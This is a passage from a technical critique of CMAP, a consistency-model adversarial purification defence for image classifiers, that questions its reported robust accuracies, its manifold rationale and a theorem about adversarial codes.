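| CMAP | 88.73% | 74.60% | 78.67% | 84.00% | 83.40% |

CMAP clearly outperforms other purifiers against ℓ∞ attacks but not against Euclidean ones. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy under PGD with a radius of 4/255 was 39.87% with CMAP, compared with 33.40% with the next best purifier. CMAP also reduced a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 78.62% to 61.93%.

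There are good reasons to doubt the robust accuracies. The attacks estimate gradients by simulating a diffusion process instead of differentiating through CMAP's 200-step search. Zhang and colleagues present the difficulty of attacking the search with gradients as an advantage, although they concede that standard attacks may not fully exploit the method. PixelDefend's robustness collapsed under an attack on its whole pipeline, and CMAP's could too. AutoAttack leaves CMAP with higher accuracy than PGD does, which suggests that at least AutoAttack is missing available perturbations.

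It is also unclear whether CMAP works by returning inputs to a manifold. A consistency model's code has as many coordinates as the image, 3,072 for CIFAR-10, so its outputs need not lie on a lower-dimensional surface. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the search runs too long, the decoded image can match the adversarial input exactly.

Their theorem about the codes of adversarial images seems to contain an error. For Gaussian data with standard deviation σₓ in every direction, it says that the codes of a clean image and its adversarial version differ by a fixed shift plus random noise. But the equation that they use to map images to codes is deterministic, and solving it gives no noise. A pixel perturbation a becomes a code shift of

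a √(1 + T²/σₓ²)

where T is the final noise level. The standard deviation of the codes is larger than that of the images by the same factor. A perturbation of 5% of a standard deviation in the image is therefore also 5% of one in the code, and moving to latent space removes none of it. CMAP probably works because it stops early, before the decoded images have reproduced the perturbation, with some help from the penalty and the vote.

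### Purifying an input that is already on the manifold

The usual argument for purification is that attacks push images off the manifold, so projecting an image back onto a decoder's surface removes most of the perturbation. But a latent attack has no off-manifold component to remove. If the purifier searches for the closest image that the attacker's own decoder can produce, that image is the adversarial image itself.

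Adding noise and then removing it helps a little more, but mainly against pixel attacks. In the Gaussian model, suppose the purifier adds noise with variance τ² and then removes it perfectly. On average, a shift along a direction with variance λ keeps a share λ/(λ + τ²) of its length. With τ² = 1, the share is 80% for λ = 4 and 9% for λ = 0.1. Purification thus removes most of a shift along low-variance directions, which pixel attacks favour in this model, and keeps most of a shift along high-variance ones, which latent attacks favour. Raising τ² to 16 would reduce the 80% to 20%, but it would also remove 80% of the differences between clean images along that direction.

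Purification could still help in a few ways. A purifier trained separately from the attacker's generator might remove artefacts that caused the misclassification. A penalty on unlikely codes could pull back an attack that moved far into the tail of the prior. Sampling random codes near the input's code and taking a majority vote could also correct an error confined to a small pocket of latent space, because most nearby codes would get the right label. If the decision boundary is nearly flat, however, symmetric noise around a code on the wrong side leaves most samples on the wrong side, so the vote does not correct the error.

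Zhang and colleagues argue that adversarial images are hard to create within the latent space of a good generator. Part of their evidence is that generated images are about as close to clean images, in MMD, as clean images are to each other, while adversarial images are far away. But the generated images they compared were ordinary, unattacked samples, and the adversarial ones came from pixel attacks. The result shows that the generator imitates clean data well, which would help an attacker hide among its outputs, but not that the classifier labels all those outputs correctly.

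They also designed an attack on CMAP that adjusts codes to raise the classifier's loss, and report that the defence remained strong. The attack forces each decoded image back to within a small pixel distance of the original, so it excludes the larger changes that make latent attacks distinctive. It also raises the classifier's loss on the image before purification, not on the images CMAP produces from it. A more demanding test would let the attacker shift codes without a pixel limit and differentiate through CMAP's whole search.
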